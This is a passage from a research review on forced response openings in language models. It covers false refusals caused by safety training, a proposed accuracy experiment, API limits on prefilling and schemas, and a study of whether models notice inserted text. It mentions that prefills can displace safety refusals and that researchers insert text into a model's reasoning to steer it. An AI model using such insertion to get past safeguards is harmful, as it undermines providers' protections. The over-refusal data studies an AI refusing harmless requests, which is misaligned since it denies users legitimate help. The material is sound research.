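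To analyse this, they considered how one training step on a harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $y$ changes the model's first-token probabilities for another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the push from the training example, and $A$ converts changes in token scores into changes in log-probability. $K$ compares how the model's parameters affect its scores for the two prompts. If $K$ is large, what the model learns about $x$ carries over to $x'$. Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. Between the harmful prompts and those that only sound harmful, $K$ was high and stayed about the same throughout safety training, while refusals of both rose together.

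Their remedy is an extra stage before safety training. It shows the model 500 harmful prompts and 250 that only sound harmful, and adjusts the middle layers so that the two groups have less similar internal states. Ordinary safety training follows. The table compares models trained with and without the extra stage:

| Model | OR-Bench answered, without → with | OKTest answered, without → with | Safe responses, without → with | MMLU, without → with |
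|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 75% → 86% | 72% → 81% | 59% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 87% → 94% | 95% → 94% | 71% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 89% → 92% | 93% → 91% | 61% → 59% |

OR-Bench and OKTest are sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, and the extra stage used no prompts from either. The loss of knowledge was small on MMLU but larger on some other tests. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, for example, fell from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues expected some loss because nothing in the method protects stored facts. A forced opening can't have caused the loss, because the tests compare the probabilities of the answer options without generating a response.

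The two explanations are compatible. In the equation, $K$ depends on the prompts and $G$ depends on the response. Lu and colleagues changed $K$ and kept the refusals, while Kim and Kim changed $G$ and kept the prompts, and both reduced false refusals. When all 256 refusals start with "I'm sorry", every example raises the probability of the same first token, and the increases add up on any prompt that resembles the training prompts. When the explanations start with "Counterfeiting" or "Engaging", the increases are spread over many tokens, few of which would suit a question about balloons. This would also explain why 15 varied phrases did less damage than one fixed phrase. Nobody seems to have tested whether combining the two remedies reduces false refusals further.

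*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) also cites several earlier studies in which surface words trigger refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces false refusals to harmless wording inside harmful training prompts, which the model learns to associate with refusing. Its remedy is to turn that wording into harmless training requests with normal answers. Training on 248 of these requests reduced false refusals more than training on about 22,000 ordinary instructions did.

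### Openings inserted at run time

An inserted opening doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't create these associations, but it can make a refusal more likely. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested three distilled R1 models by starting their reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." Without this sentence, the models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests in XSTest. Adding it raised that share by about 40 percentage points. Compliance with the test's 250 harmless requests, which had been close to 100%, fell by less than 2% in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models and by more in the 7-billion-parameter model. A longer safety text increased both correct and false refusals.

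The sentence contains no reference to danger or refusal, which may be why it did so little harm. Reminders with a stronger safety message can stop a model from answering plain factual questions. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) tested SafeRemind, a method that inserts such reminders while the model reasons. SafeRemind lowered scores by only 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 on GPQA, but it led to a relatively high rate of refusals on harmless XSTest prompts, and the model tended to avoid questions such as "What kind of drug is crack?"

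The model refuses that question, even though it could almost certainly answer it correctly. A test that counts only right answers would record the refusal as a loss of factual accuracy. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tried to separate refusals from lost accuracy in *The Alignment Veto*. They asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and scored each answer by how close it came to the national average, with 1 as a perfect match. When a model refused, they scored its first-token probabilities for the possible answers instead.

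On the 29 most sensitive questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 and the models' open answers scored 0.690. In OLMo-3-32B, the refusal rate on these questions rose from 9% to 36% over three stages of training, while the score of the answers it did give rose from 0.599 to 0.667. Safety training therefore seems to have blocked answers without erasing what the model had learned. But the gap between hidden and open answers is small, and the refused questions may have been easier to predict. The questions concern public opinion, so the result may not apply to questions about names and dates. Still, the result is a good reason to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

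### Testing a safety opening on factual questions

No published experiment appears to have measured how inserting a safety opening affects a model's accuracy on closed-book questions, which it has to answer from memory. Existing scores don't show this effect. Jeung and colleagues found that the MMLU score stayed stable after they trained a model to use their safety opening, but the usual scoring method would have skipped the phrase.

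The closest experiment is an older one. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) tested 50 phrases about certainty by adding each one after trivia questions and letting the model continue. On 200 questions from TriviaQA, GPT-3 was right 63% of the time with no phrase, 66% after "Online says it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 42% after "I'm certain it's". Averaged over all phrases and four question sets, GPT-3 scored 47% after hedges and 40% after expressions of certainty. GPT-4's gap on TriviaQA was only about 3 points, with 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after expressions of certainty.

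Zhou and colleagues found a possible reason in web text. On question-and-answer sites, phrases such as "I'm sure" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers, while hedges such as "It could be" were about twice as common in answers. A phrase that usually appears in questions may be a poor start to an answer. A safety opening could have a similar effect, because people rarely mention safety before answering a question such as "What is the capital of Belarus?" But modern chat models seem less sensitive to such phrases than GPT-3 was. The phrases in this experiment also led straight into the answer, unlike a full sentence about safety.

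A direct test would be cheap. It needs only an open model, a set of factual questions with short answers, and three conditions:

1. The model starts its response freely.
2. The response starts with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "Let's think about the question first".
3. The response starts with "Let's think about safety first".

The neutral sentence is needed because any extra text before the answer may help recall, as filler text did in Gekhman and colleagues' work. Each condition should be run twice, once with reasoning allowed and once with the answer required immediately after the opening. Comparing the two runs would show whether the opening phrase affects recall itself or only how much the model reasons before answering.

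The questions should include both well-known and obscure facts, since models depend more on reasoning for the obscure ones. A separate group of questions should contain alarming words but have harmless answers, like the question about crack. Graders should sort the responses into right answers, wrong answers, admissions of not knowing, and refusals on safety grounds. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) used a similar separation to test a safety instruction in the prompt. It measured how often models answered medical questions they shouldn't have answered, and separately measured their accuracy on questions that had an answer.

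The test also needs far more than 200 questions. Every condition would use the same questions, so the difference in accuracy between two conditions depends only on the questions that are answered correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For example, if the safety opening changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, 2,000 questions give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a true change of 2 points about 80% of the time.

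An inserted phrase will probably have little effect on accuracy for ordinary facts if the model reasons as usual afterwards. Most of the lost answers will probably be refusals of harmless questions that contain alarming words. A larger loss on obscure facts would suggest that the phrase had shortened the reasoning. For a trained opening, researchers should also record how often the model writes the phrase before a factual answer, because the phrase can't reduce accuracy on factual questions if the model writes it only for harmful requests.

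## What deployed products allow and forbid

Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models don't let customers write the start of a response, so testing a safety opening requires an open model. Both companies offer schemas instead, but a safety refusal can bypass the schema. Most of the evidence on products comes from the companies' own documentation, which is reliable about what an interface accepts but seldom includes measurements of how a design choice affects accuracy or safety.

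### How Anthropic dropped prefilling

In 2024, Anthropic recommended prefilling for getting JSON output, skipping introductions and keeping Claude in character during role-play. The first restriction, in place by October 2025, was that prefilling worked only when the model's extended thinking was off, according to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*.

In November 2025, Anthropic released a test version of structured outputs, which guarantee that a response fits a schema. Twelve weeks later it released Claude Opus 4.6, which rejects any request that ends with a partly written response. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model launched in October 2026, also rejects these requests.

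The reason Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives for rejecting prefills is that models have become more capable and better at following instructions, so most tasks that used prefills no longer need them. That explains why developers can manage without prefills, but not why the API should reject them. Two other reasons seem likely, though the guide mentions neither. A prefill can displace a refusal, and it makes a reasoning model skip its reasoning.

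The guide suggests a replacement for each common use:

| Use of the prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format or a label | Ask for the format and retry if necessary, or enforce a schema |
| Skipping the introduction | Ask for a direct answer, and delete any introduction that still appears |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | Write a clear prompt |
| Continuing an interrupted response | Quote the end of the response in a user message and ask Claude to continue |
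| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Put them in a user message or supply them through tools |

A schema is the only remaining way to control which tokens the model can produce. Losing the other controls matters little for most products, because a program can easily delete an unwanted opening such as "Here is the summary". A researcher who needs the response to start with a particular word has no comparable workaround.

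Anthropic blocks some other ways of controlling a model's output. According to its *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any temperature setting other than the default, so customers can't ask for greedy decoding. The API also rejects reasoning that a customer has edited before sending it back, so customers can't insert "Let's think about safety first" there.

Since September 2026, several new Claude models have also rejected requests that force a function call. Anthropic recommends enforcing the format of the arguments instead and letting the model decide whether to call the function. The release notes give no reason for the change, but it removes the setting that did the most damage in Fan's tests.

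### Which models still accept a prefill

The best comparison across companies is a by-product of a study on another subject. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, needed to insert meaningless text before the answers of 13 models. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and marked the ones that didn't permit prefilling. The table combines their list with Anthropic's documentation:

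| Provider | Accepts a prefill | Rejects a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Claude 4.6 and later models |
| OpenAI | None of those tested | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | None of those tested |
| Open-weight models | DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-5 and three others | None of those tested |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted prefills, but Anthropic had scheduled the model's retirement for 30 November 2026. The result for Gemini 3 Flash may not hold for Google's later models. Anyone running an open-weights model controls its input and can insert any opening, though a company that hosts the model for others could still prevent its users from doing so.

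Outside researchers can't repeat most of the experiments that force a first word on the newest Claude and GPT models. They can instead ask the model to write the opening, but the responses that comply may differ in other ways from those that don't. Baherwani and colleagues warn of this selection effect in their results for the three models that rejected prefills.

### Refusals outside the schema

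A strict schema would block "I'm sorry" as the start of a response, just as it blocks "I don't know". OpenAI's API has avoided this since Structured Outputs launched. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that the model can still refuse an unsafe request, with the refusal in a separate field of the API response. The developer's program should check that field before it reads the JSON. To make this possible, either the mask must allow the start of a refusal as well as the opening brace, or the system must detect the refusal in some other way.

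Anthropic reports a refusal through the stop reason, a label that records why the response ended. According to *Claude API Structured Output*, an independent guide, a safety refusal overrides the schema, and the request still returns the standard HTTP success code. Anthropic also lists a refused request in a batch as "succeeded", with "refusal" as the stop reason. Software that checks only whether the request succeeded could therefore treat a refusal as the requested data. Each refusal also includes the category of policy behind it, so a developer can count refusals separately from other failures.

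Some of these refusals don't depend on how Claude begins its response. Claude Opus 5 has separate classifiers that look for cybersecurity risks, and a refusal can come before any output or partway through a response. A system that can stop a response partway through relies less on the first few tokens than ordinary safety training does.

OpenAI's refusal field is for safety, and it doesn't help when the input lacks the answer. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a developer asked for a way to let the model decline when, for example, an image contained nothing to extract. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs warns that the model always tries to fit the schema, which can cause hallucinations if the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence then. Usman's tests with GPT-5.5 suggest that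 this works only if the schema permits those values.

The same guide describes a failure in OpenAI's older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. If nothing in the conversation asks for JSON, the model may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit. JSON allows any amount of whitespace before the first brace, so the mask probably allows those tokens while blocking the words the model would otherwise write. The API now returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the conversation.

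### Applying the schema after the reasoning

Software that runs a reasoning model can delay enforcing the schema, much as CRANE does, by starting the mask only after the control token that closes the reasoning block. The mask then can't cut the reasoning short, although describing the schema in the prompt may still influence the reasoning. Claude's API suits this method because it returns the reasoning in separate blocks before the reply text.

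The delay helps only if the model reasons. Claude models since 4.6 can adjust how much they reason, and they may answer an easy query directly. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 as an exception because it reasons before almost every reply at high effort settings. Short questions about obscure facts may look easy, but they gained the most from reasoning in tests by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues. If the model skips reasoning and the schema has only an answer field, it has to commit to an answer immediately.

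Putting a reasoning field at the start of the schema helps prevent this. According to OpenAI's guide, the company's models write fields in the order the schema lists them, and the guide's mathematics example puts the steps before the final answer.

Long reasoning can also leave too few tokens for the answer. In Claude's API, a single token limit covers both the reasoning and the reply, so a limit that was more than enough for a short JSON object may cut the object off, or leave no room for it, once the model reasons first. Developers who turn on reasoning should raise the limit and check for incomplete responses.

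### From refusals to safe completions

A model trained either to comply or to refuse has to choose between the two before it writes any of the answer. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a different approach, called safe completions, with GPT-5. The training penalises unsafe content according to its severity and rewards helpfulness in responses that stay within OpenAI's policies, instead of rewarding the model for refusing when it should.

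The difference matters most for dual-use questions, where the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, a model can answer a question about how a disease spreads by explaining the general mechanism and leaving out laboratory details. Its first words don't have to commit it to helping or refusing, because the rest of the response can still give more or less detail.

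OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. When GPT-5 Thinking did produce unsafe content, it was less severe. The two products differ in more than their safety training, but OpenAI also ran controlled experiments and found that safe completions did especially well on dual-use questions. The comparison of the two products doesn't isolate the effect of the response's opening, because both models reason before they reply and could make the main decision before the visible response begins.

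Safe completions may also make the refusal field less informative. If a partial answer fits the schema, the field could stay empty, and the developer's program would have no sign that the model had left something out.

### When a model notices inserted text

Even where a product accepts prefills, the model may not treat the inserted text as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, tested this. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, and afterwards asked the model whether any of its earlier output had come from someone else.

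Claude Opus 4.5 flagged the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never flagged text that it had written itself. It also often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything:

| Where the text appeared | Flagged it but followed it | Abandoned it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

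This test put imitation reasoning in the visible reply because the API didn't accept text in Claude's real reasoning. Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of these cases under the strongest prompting tried. Models rarely raised the subject without being asked. In a separate test with altered conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so when simply asked to continue.

These results are compatible with the theory that prefilling is exact conditioning, because the text a model can detect is text it would have been unlikely to write. When Wang and colleagues had another model reword the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but were not consistently more likely to abandon it. Whether a model returned to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the text contradicted its preference.

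An experiment with an unusual prefill may therefore measure the model's reaction to inserted text as well as the effect of the words. The risk is probably small for a single common token such as "I", and greater for the openings of about 25 words in this study. Wang and colleagues recommend separately reporting how often models flag inserted text and how often they abandon it. Researchers can also take openings from the model's own samples where possible. In the proposed test of safety openings, the neutral sentence controls for part of this problem if the model is about equally unlikely to write either sentence. With an open model, researchers can check this by comparing the two probabilities.
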